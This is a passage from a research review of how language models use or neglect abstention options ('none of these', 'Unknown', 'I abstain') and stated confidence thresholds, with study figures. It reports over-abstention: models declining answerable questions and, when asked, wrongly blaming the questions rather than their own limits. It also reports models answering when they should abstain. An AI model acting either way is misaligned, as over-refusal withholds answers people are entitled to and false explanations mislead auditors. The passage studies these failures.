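The prompt in those arithmetic tests included the instruction "Respond solely with A or B", so GPT-4o may have been following it. Góral and colleagues tested this by varying the rest of the prompt. One version included a warning that the answer might not be among the options, another had no warning, and a third required the model to choose even if both options were wrong. The researchers counted a response as good if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum.

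Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both options on 99% of questions with the warning and on almost none without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 97% with the warning, 65% without it and 57% when obliged to choose. These models could detect that both options were wrong, but whether they rejected them depended on the prompt. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose an option when the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", while Llama 3.1 405B always objected to the nouns. Of 50 human volunteers given three questions with no correct option among 27 ordinary ones, 14 spotted none of them.

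Plain obedience cannot explain the false answers in the two 2026 studies above, because both sets of prompts told the models that they could abstain. A weaker form of obedience might explain them, if models take the list as the set of permitted outputs and pay less attention to an exception mentioned in the instructions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test this, using questions about long passages from the QuALITY benchmark. The researchers deleted the right answers and either allowed the model to reply "none" or printed "none of these" as one of the options. Both versions had the same number of options. This table gives false-answer rates for seven of the eleven text models in the study.

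| Model | "None" allowed by the instructions | "None of these" printed in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 46% |

Printing the option lowered the rate in all eleven models. The drop was very large for Qwen3-8B, which almost never abstained when it was merely permitted to, but chose the printed option more than half the time. For such models, much of the failure comes from choosing only among the listed answers. Printing the option made little difference for the strongest model.

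The comparison is also evidence against the idea that models automatically eliminate "none of these". If they did, printing the option would have no effect. The models answered with their reasoning modes off or set as low as possible, so the figures do not represent their best performance.

### An expectation that the answer is listed

If models give false answers because they treat the list as always containing the right one, telling them that it may be missing should help. Kim and Jung compared three instructions on questions the models had solved consistently. The first stated only the scoring, the second also told the model to abstain when uncertain, and the third told it to abstain when no listed option was valid. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave false answers to 9% of the questions with the third instruction, compared with 31% with the first and 33% with the second. GPT-5 mini did so on 13%, compared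 with 24% and 22%. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

Advice about uncertainty does little for a model that is confident in its choice. The third instruction directs the model to check whether its answer is in the list. The large improvement suggests that models don't usually do this unprompted.

Explanations and examples in the prompt can also help models recognise that a question has no suitable option. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o did so 29% of the time when the prompt fully explained that possible answer, and 5% when the prompt only named it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 18% and 4% of the time, and its rate rose to 41% when the prompt included worked examples of unusual answers.

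Not all of this is better judgement. When the prompt suggested that "no suitable option" was the answer, GPT-3.5 chose that answer on every question where it was correct, but its accuracy on questions with one right option fell from 62% to 11%. The suggestion mostly replaced one bias with another. Studies that alter every question and test only one prompt cannot detect this, so Handler and colleagues included unaltered questions as well.

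So part of the explanation is that models expect the answer to be listed, and a prompt can weaken that expectation. It isn't the whole explanation, because every model in Kim and Jung's comparison still gave false answers after an explicit warning. These experiments don't show whether models learn the expectation from exam questions. Settling that would require training otherwise identical models with and without questions that have no valid option.

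The nearest evidence comes from Góral and colleagues, who compared models at different stages of training. Without a warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which has had no training in following instructions or human preferences, detected the missing answer on 99% of sums. The version trained on human preferences detected it on 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% in its base version to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences. Later training changes the behaviour, but not in one direction, and the comparison provides little evidence about exam questions in particular.

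### Elimination itself

"Elimination" covers two claims here. One is that models reach an answer by ruling out the other options, which leaves them with a wrong answer when the right one is missing. The other is that models rule out the abstention option itself.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the first claim. They took the questions that each model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, and turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. A model that had ruled out the wrong options should call them false. GPT-4o did so for only 73% of the wrong options on MMLU, and Llama 3 70B for 42%, although both accepted the right options at least 95% of the time. The researchers concluded that models choose the "least incorrect" option without deciding that the others are wrong. This is closer to ranking than to elimination. In the wasp-sting question, such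 a model would rank adrenaline first and the antihistamine second, so it would choose the antihistamine when adrenaline is removed.

Ranking would also explain why "none of these" is difficult. Every other option answers the question directly, and a model can compare how well each one fits. "None of these" is right only if all the others fall short of an absolute standard, which a ranking doesn't provide.

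Eltahir and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from ruling out wrong options. Their method, answer pooling, takes several questions about the same passage and merges their options. With five questions of four options each, the model gets one list of 20 and has to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that relied on ruling out three weak alternatives now has to rule out 19, including the right answers to the other four questions. The researchers call the loss of accuracy the *elimination credit*.

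On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, a credit of about 3 points, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, a credit of about 24 points. The longer list and the unfamiliar task did not cause these drops. When the researchers kept the list at 20 options but replaced the wrong ones with answers to questions from unrelated groups, all eleven text models did at least as well as on the ordinary test.

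The control shows that plausible alternatives cause the loss, but it doesn't show that models eliminate options, as the term "elimination credit" implies. A model that ranks options with some error, without eliminating any, would also do worse as the number of plausible options grows. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the researchers traced the drop to cases where it picked another question's answer, which fits either explanation. The method does establish that an ordinary four-option score overstates the ability of weaker models more than that of strong ones.

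The most suggestive evidence for the second claim comes from *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. The researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the Above" and told the models to choose it after ruling out everything else. With three wrong options beside it, a model choosing at random would pick it 25% of the time. On difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, Gemma 3 4B picked it 8% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 17%. GPT-5.2 picked it about 50% of the time, although it had answered 78.5% of the unaltered questions correctly. Guo and colleagues interpret the below-chance rates as an active aversion to abstaining.

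Rates below chance show that the choice wasn't random, but a model would also produce them if it found the wrong options plausible. In GPT-5.2, each added wrong option reduced the abstention rate three to four times as much as it reduced accuracy on intact questions. We would expect this if the model abstains only when no other option looks good enough, because each added option is another one that might.

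*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) separates the two readings better because it varied how plausible the wrong options were. It tested a group of decision models on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models selected it in 93% to 100% of lists when the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. The share was 79% to 88% with the wrong choices written for each question in HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, and 7% to 37% with the original wrong choices in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A model that habitually eliminated "none of the above" would have done so in the random lists too.

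Models sometimes answer without enough information even when there are no options to eliminate. Handler and colleagues also gave their five models open-ended health questions that lacked necessary details but contained no obvious danger signs. The models answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases. When the missing details came with signs of an emergency, the models gave advice without proper urgency in only 5% to 36% of cases. (GPT-5.4, one of the five models, judged all the replies for these rates, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7, another of the five, judged them too and mostly agreed.) A general readiness to answer when nothing looks alarming probably contributes to the multiple-choice results too.

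The experiments described here show which options models chose, so elimination is an inference from those choices. Direct evidence would be written reasoning in which a model considered "none of these" and gave a reason for dismissing it. The closest work on reasoning is *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), which examined what models wrote when they saw the options without the question. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from that reasoning at well above chance, so the reasoning was at least consistent with the choice. But picking a listed answer without seeing the question is a different problem from dismissing "none of these".

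A model's written reasoning may not show whether it treated the option as a wrong answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which models over-use an "Unknown" option even though their reasoning often reaches the right answer. If a model can reason its way to an answer and still choose "Unknown", it could also reason that the question can't be determined and still choose an answer. Counting explicit dismissals of the option would still be easy, because the prompts used by Handler and colleagues already ask for a short rationale with each answer.

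The experiments are best explained, at least roughly, by models ranking the options and seldom checking whether the best one is good enough. Ignorance cannot explain false answers to simple sums, nor can obedience when the prompt permits abstention. Models often choose "none of these" when the alternatives are poor, which doesn't fit a fixed habit of crossing it off. The expectation that an answer is present is still a contributing cause, because a warning helps so much.

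### How the wording changes the result

Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the abstention option while keeping the questions the same. On average, the models chose "None of the Above" most often, "I don't know" less often and "I need assistance" least. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose them about 50%, 25% and 20% of the time, respectively. Even when the only other option was wrong, the 17 models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Doubts about individual questions matter less when comparing the wordings, because any flawed question was equally flawed under all three.

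Part of the gap is reasonable, because a model that knows the treatment but can't find it among the options should choose "None of the Above". "I don't know" would be false, since it describes the model's knowledge rather than the options. But a model that noticed the treatment was missing should still have chosen "I don't know" when every other option was wrong. GPT-5.2 instead gave more wrong answers, so the wording evidently affects whether it abstains.

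The researchers then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, telling the models to use the first if they could confidently rule out every answer and the second if they were unsure. The models chose "I don't know" on only 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the dataset, and chose wrong answers on 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" on fewer than 1%.

The extra option attracted some of the answers that a model was unsure about in only four of the 17 models. Among the rest, wrong answers became less common in some models and more common in others. For GPT-5.2, the direction of the change varied by dataset and reversed when the model reasoned step by step first. Its changes without step-by-step reasoning were only 2 or 3 percentage points on 400 questions, which could be chance. Several small models changed far more, with wrong answers rising by 10 to 30 points in some tests.

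Guo and colleagues suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority because training on human feedback rewards helpful-sounding replies, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler one is that models may have little experience of choosing "I need assistance", which almost never appears as an exam answer, while "None of the Above" is common. Either way, "cannot determine" may not work as well as "none of these", so a developer should test it separately even if both lead to the same outcome for the user.

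### A medical benchmark where the option helped

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, reached a more favourable conclusion about explicit abstention options. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, presents medical questions in four versions, with and without an abstention option and with and without a key clinical detail. GPT-4.1 mini chose and removed the detail. Unlike the studies above, MedAbstain leaves the correct option in the list and makes the question unanswerable by withholding information about the patient.

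The researchers measured uncertainty by counting the options a model could not rule out. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's probabilities into a set of options designed to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. For most models, adding an abstention option enlarged this set much more than removing the clinical detail did, and making both changes enlarged it the most. The researchers conclude that including an explicit abstention option leads to safer abstention. GPT-4.1 was an exception in some tests, where its accuracy and uncertainty rose together. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

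Some of the effect may be mechanical, because adding an option gives the set one more thing to include. A model also can't select an abstention option until it is offered, so some rise in abstention is guaranteed. The human check is more informative. Annotators judged that abstaining was right in 78% of the questions with a detail removed. They agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should.

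These results are compatible with the others. An explicit option makes abstention possible and can greatly reduce false answers, as the QuALITY comparison showed, but most models still abstain far less often than a doctor would want. The option is worth including in a medical product, provided nobody takes its presence as evidence that the model will use it.

### The best recent models

The strongest models in these studies did much better than average. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave false answers to 10% of the altered QuALITY questions when "none of these" was in the list. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5 gave false answers to 10% and 12% of all the altered mathematics questions. Under-use of the option is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and it may be even lower in newer ones.

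The rates were not low in every subject. With pooled options and no printed "none", Gemini 3.8 Flash gave false answers to 17% of the altered questions on QuALITY, 31% on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, 38% on graduate-level science questions and 54% on medical questions with images. Good accuracy did not ensure a low rate either. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right about 75% of the time when the answer was in the pool, but when it was missing, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave false answers to 28% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 70%.

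With "none of these" printed, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a low abstention error, but it also declined 18% of the questions whose right answer was still in the list.

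## When models abstain too readily or ignore the stakes

When Gemini 3.8 Flash declined questions whose right answer was listed, many of those abstentions were probably false. Some prompts make false abstention far more common. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three models on true/false logic problems, then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third answer. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, although every problem had a provable answer. The paper calls this *abstention inflation*.

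### "Unknown" as a third answer

Each problem gave some facts and a conclusion to be judged true or false. Half the problems came from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles that need up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
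| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

The wording of the third answer hardly affected how often models abstained. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked about as well as "Unknown". With "Triangular" or "Cerulean", which had nothing to do with the task, abstention stayed within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown". In one reply, the model wrote that it could not determine the truth of the conclusion and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers infer that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. That reply also fits the simpler explanation that a model in doubt will use any spare answer to express its doubt.

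To find out whether the models could have answered, the researchers removed the option to abstain and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. Accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 32% of the answers (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). Accuracy varied a lot across models and datasets. GPT-5.4 nano got 52.5% on FLD, which is indistinguishable from guessing, while the highest accuracy was 83.4%.

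The 19.8-point drop also makes the option look worse than it was, because the test counts an abstention as an error. With "Unknown" available, the models answered about 65.5% of the problems and got 59.5% of the full set right. About 91% of their answers were correct, up from 79% when they had to answer every problem. Out of every 100 problems, the option turned about 20 right answers and 15 errors into abstentions. That trade is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as an abstention.

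The reasons the models gave are harder to defend. When the researchers asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem was unanswerable, the models chose the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time, although every one of these problems was answerable. An auditor who relied on such explanations would look for faults in the questions instead of in the model. The abstentions weren't arbitrary, though, because the models chose "Unknown" 85% of the time on a separate set of problems that had no determinate answer, compared with 34.5% on the answerable ones.

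### Reasoning traces and internal layers

The researchers argue that the models often work out the right answer and then override it in their final response. In the first of two checks, a separate classifier read each model's written reasoning and judged whether it supported the conclusion, contradicted it or left it open. The classifier failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of the reasoning when models had no option to abstain and 37.0% when they did, so the reasoning changed much less than the answers did.

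But the classifier was little use on the problems that matter most, those where the models had abstained. It found the right answer in the reasoning in 40.6% of cases and the wrong one in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concede this and base their claim on the rerun instead.

The second check used Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, and the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities. Offering the option raised the probability of "Unknown" sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was largest in a version trained on example replies (instruction tuning), smaller in the base version, and close to zero in a version trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone.

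This is decent evidence that instruction tuning contributes, but weak evidence of an override. The researchers did not look for "true" or "false" in the middle layers, and we would expect some late rise whenever a prompt adds a word to the permitted answers. Their tests on Gemma 4 support the link with instruction tuning in the smaller models, but at 26 and 31 billion parameters, the tuned and base versions abstained at similar rates.

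### Why four-option questions barely changed

Adding "Unknown" to 2,000 ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any of the four datasets. Presenting the true/false problems as A, B and C changed little, so the letter labels don't explain the difference between the two formats. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either, because GPT-5.4 nano abstained on only 5.6% of the questions in LogiQA, a four-option reasoning test, even though it got only half of them right without the "Unknown" option.

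The number of options may matter, but the two kinds of question also came from different datasets. FLD and FOLIO were built with three labels, "true", "false" and "unknown", so "unknown" can be the correct answer. Exam questions with four options nearly always list the right answer. Separating these explanations would require posing the same logic problems with two candidate answers and with four.

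### Image models

The same model can abstain too much on some inputs and too little on others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested whether models that read images could pick the right description of a bird, dog, car, aircraft or dish. Adding "None of the above" to a list that still included the right description lowered InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on birds from 61.4% to 55.7%.

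They then blurred the photographs. InternVL chose "None of the above" for 85% to 97% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 5% to 10%. Without that option, both models had been right on roughly a third of the blurred birds when the descriptions were equally long, against 25% for guessing, so InternVL's caution was mostly sensible and Qwen's persistence was not. (Strictly, "none of the above" was the wrong answer, since the right description was listed. "Cannot tell from this photograph" would have been correct, but the list did not include it.)

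When the photographs were clear but the list contained no correct description, InternVL chose "None of the above" for only 18% of the birds and 34% of the dogs. Its near-total abstention on blurred images was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would abstain when the correct answer was missing. Both models are small and date from before 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### A stated threshold with almost no effect

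An operator who knows how serious an error would be can write a confidence threshold into the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such thresholds. The prompt wording came from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, who now prefer to state the rule as a reward for abstaining. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0.

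Moon breaks compliance into three requirements: abstention must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. A prompt that names the abstention reply helps only with the first requirement, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself.

The main test used 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), taken from three stages of training. Moon asked them short factual questions, first with only the scoring rule and then with one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

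This table gives the share of questions on which the final versions of two of these models, and six others, abstained.

| Model | Rule only, 0.5 | Rule only, 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 5% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
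| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 23% | 24% | 39% | 39% |

OLMo 3 7B already abstains on 97% of questions and can hardly abstain more, so its figures could understate its sensitivity to the threshold. The last four models could have abstained much more often, but their figures changed by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes in wording also had large effects. With the threshold fixed at 0.75, average abstention was 9% with a request for a short reply, 24% with the rule stated as penalty points, and 10% and 35% with two paraphrases of the rule. It was 55% with no threshold and an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

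### A consistency test

A flat average could hide sensible decisions on individual questions, so Moon also checked each question at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it declines to name the capital of Australia when it needs to be 50% sure but answers when it needs to be 90% sure. No single estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions. With the scoring rule alone, such contradictions occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% in the worst of the 12 versions.

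Some of these may not be failures, because the number in the prompt might change how sure the model is, and some reversals could be noise. Passing the test doesn't prove compliance either. With the "I abstain" line, contradictions fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, mostly because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold.

The models may fail to follow a threshold because they cannot estimate how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by including the probability in the prompt, which showed a model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

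Some of them relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the probability they were given, which makes the test harder to interpret. They also did better (0.18) when the prompt omitted the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with the question present, yet it barely responded to the threshold when it had to judge its own answers. Supplying the missing estimate is therefore not enough for most of these models, and a model that can apply a rule to a given number won't necessarily apply it unprompted.

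### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to let the model always answer and use a separate gate outside the model to decide whether to release the answer. Moon built a simple one. The model gave its best guess, and Moon used a second prompt to ask whether that guess was correct. The gate converted the resulting P(True) score to a probability, using questions with known answers, and released the guess if the probability was above the threshold.

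| Threshold | Coverage with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy of those answers | Coverage with the outside gate | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The gate's coverage falls by design as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate clearly outscored the "I abstain" line. It scored 0.092 marks per question more than a system that always abstains, while the line scored 0.025 more and perfect selection would have scored 0.237 more. Most of the gate's advantage probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that it chose better ones. At 0.75, the difference between the two methods was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both were within 0.01 marks of always abstaining.

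All this depended on calibrating the gate with questions like the ones it would face. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, which asks about both popular and obscure subjects, it answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. It scored below always abstaining and below the "I abstain" line. A given confidence score presumably meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA, so the gate released too many wrong answers. When calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did less harm. If an operator's users start asking harder questions, the gate could release too many wrong answers without any change in the software.

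Moon also tried to train the behaviour into OLMo 3 7B, using examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds fixed this, so that the model answered more questions at lower thresholds. But under both kinds of training, asking for a reply of a few words made the model answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 1% or 5%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which then scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen in training. The failure isn't inevitable, but trusting such training without testing it under many wordings would be risky.

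### Larger models and larger penalties

All of Moon's models had 32 billion parameters or fewer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with RiskEval. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than about 99% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, most of the models were wrong most of the time, yet they kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose. Telling them to reply "ABSTAIN" if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

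The researchers then applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence afterwards, which improved every model's score. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to just under 0, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0 and −1 is close to the worst possible. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it.

The models' stated confidence on this exam was also far too high, so all ten scored below zero at those penalties even when the threshold was applied for them. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its actual accuracy by 84 points on average.

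Some frontier models respond to the stakes, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues used their scoring rule to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. According to Moon's summary, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a system that always abstains. Moon also describes work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which frontier models refused more often as penalties grew. Those models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

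Model size probably explains part of the disagreement, since RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper models than Kalai and colleagues did. Wording may explain some of the rest. Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining, while RiskEval threatened a penalty for errors. Moon cites another 2026 study, I-CALM, in which rewards had much more effect. But the reward had no effect on Moon's small models either, so wording alone can't explain the disagreement.

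### Bias tests with an undetermined answer

Bias tests measure both kinds of failure with matched questions. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. According to *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), each item has a short story about two people from different social groups, a question, and three answers: either person, or "unknown". In an invented example, a young man and an older woman both take a computing test, and the question is who struggled with it. The story doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is right, and choosing the woman suggests a stereotype about age. A longer version adds that the man ran out of time and the woman finished early, which makes the man the correct answer and "unknown" wrong.

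A model that always chose "unknown" would score 100% on the ambiguous stories and 0% on the clear ones, and it would look unbiased to anyone who saw only the first score. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows a mild version of this pattern. It scored 100% on ambiguous stories and 84.6% on clear ones, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of its test results. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.9% on the clear stories. Over-abstention is a likely cause of the lower score, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the model answered "unknown" or named the wrong person.

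The pattern isn't universal. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian version, found that most models did better on the clear stories, while a few did notably worse on them. The wording of the third answer can also decide the result. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), written for Bangladesh, found in a pilot that models almost never chose a literal translation of "unknown", so it used "not enough information" instead. With the literal translation, the study could have concluded that the models were badly biased or unable to abstain, when the wording caused much of the problem.

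### How over-use and under-use fit together

The studies that remove the right answer found too little abstention, while several of the studies above found too much. Qwen3-8B did both. It almost never replied "none" when the instructions merely allowed it, but it declined about 90% of ordinary factual questions when the prompt included Moon's "I abstain" line. A general tendency to answer or to abstain can't explain both results, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and prompts.

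The most important factor seems to be whether abstention is listed among the few replies a model may give. Models often used "unknown" when it was listed beside "true" and "false", and "I abstain" when it was one of only two permitted forms of reply. Weaker models often ignored permission to abstain when it appeared only in the instructions. A warning that the right answer may be missing also helped, while the size of a stated threshold or penalty usually had little effect. The exact wording matters in some settings (the Bangla pilot, the medical questions with "I need assistance") and hardly at all in others, such as the English logic problems. Larger models are less extreme on several of these tests, though RiskEval shows that capable models can still ignore a penalty of 100 points.

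A high abstention rate therefore shows that the prompt can get a model to abstain, but not that the model abstained in the right cases. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When forced to answer, it got 32% of those right, so about 155 of its abstentions were false. A lower rate doesn't mean a model is worse, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, leaving its net score almost the same.

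In a product with a certified error rate, putting "answer only if you are 95% sure" in the prompt doesn't set a threshold of 95%. An assessor can check whether the system follows a stated threshold by running the same cases at two thresholds, then forcing it to answer the cases it declined. If the stricter threshold doesn't reduce the number of answers, or if the forced answers are right about as often as the others, the system is abstaining for some reason other than the stated threshold.

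## Telling "no" from "cannot determine" when evidence is incomplete

Many automated checks search a set of records and find nothing, as when a compliance tool looks for payments to a banned supplier or a hospital system looks for a warning on a drug label. The right output may then be "no" or "cannot determine", depending on whether the records cover everything the question is about.

### One file, three versions

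Suppose a regulator has banned companies from paying a supplier called Northgate. An AI system has to check whether one company paid Northgate in 2025. The company's file lists 40 payments by payee and amount, without dates, and none went to Northgate. The file comes in three versions, which differ only in the heading above the list.

| Heading on the list | Correct output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
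| "All supplier payments, 2025" | No | A payment to Northgate would be on the list |
| "Supplier payments, 2025: sample for review" | Cannot determine | The sample may have missed a payment to Northgate |
| "All supplier payments, 2024" | Cannot determine | The list is complete, but for the wrong year |

The list supports a "no" only if it is complete for the period it covers and that period includes all of 2025. A single payment to Northgate in the 2025 sample is enough to support a "yes", however many other payments are missing.

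The sample still provides some evidence. If the company made 400 payments in 2025 and the 40 are a random sample, the sample would miss a single payment to Northgate 90% of the time. A reviewer who had put the chance of one such payment at 20% should still put it at about 18% after finding none. With a random sample of 320 payments, the chance would fall to just below 5%, so a system with a threshold of 95% could answer "no". But this calculation works only if the system knows the sample's size and that it is random, and the heading gives neither fact.

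### Three ways to read a missing fact

Under a closed-world reading, anything missing from the record is treated as false. Passengers read a railway timetable this way when they assume that no train runs at 3 a.m. because none is listed. Under an open-world reading, anything missing is treated as unknown. For example, someone who isn't in your phone contacts may still have a phone. A locally closed reading treats missing facts as false only for the kinds of fact that the record covers completely. If a company's file holds every payment but only some meeting notes, and nothing in it mentions Northgate, the system can conclude that the company did not pay Northgate, but not whether anyone met its staff.

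Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether language models apply the reading that the prompt specifies. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but contains nothing about approval. The claim that the service may go live is unknown under the open-world reading and false under the closed-world reading. Under the locally closed reading, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists permission to go live among the facts that the record covers completely.

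The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each posed under all three readings. In 128 of them, the record settles the answer whichever reading applies. In the other 192, the answer changes with the reading, and the researchers counted a scenario as correct only if the model was right under all three. A system that always treated missing facts as unknown would get 70% of the questions right but none of those 192 scenarios, so overall accuracy can hide this failure. In a second test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information.

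| Model | All questions: correct | 192 scenarios: correct under all three readings | Locally closed reading: correct when a missing fact meant "false" | Asked for more information when the missing fact meant "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 80% | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
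| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 0% |

Most of the stronger models' errors were false abstentions. Under the locally closed reading, Mistral Medium 3.5 always answered "unknown" when it should have, but it often gave the same answer when the prompt stated that the record was complete. A compliance tool with this fault would keep requesting documents after the file contained enough to answer the question. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions were clear.

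When Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and a partial one, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a fact missing from the partial source as false in 30% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never made this error, but it failed to treat a fact missing from the complete source as false in 14% of the relevant cases.

These were formal puzzles built from templates, and the prompt always stated which facts were complete. In a real file, the reader often has to work out which facts are complete.

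### When the system has to judge completeness

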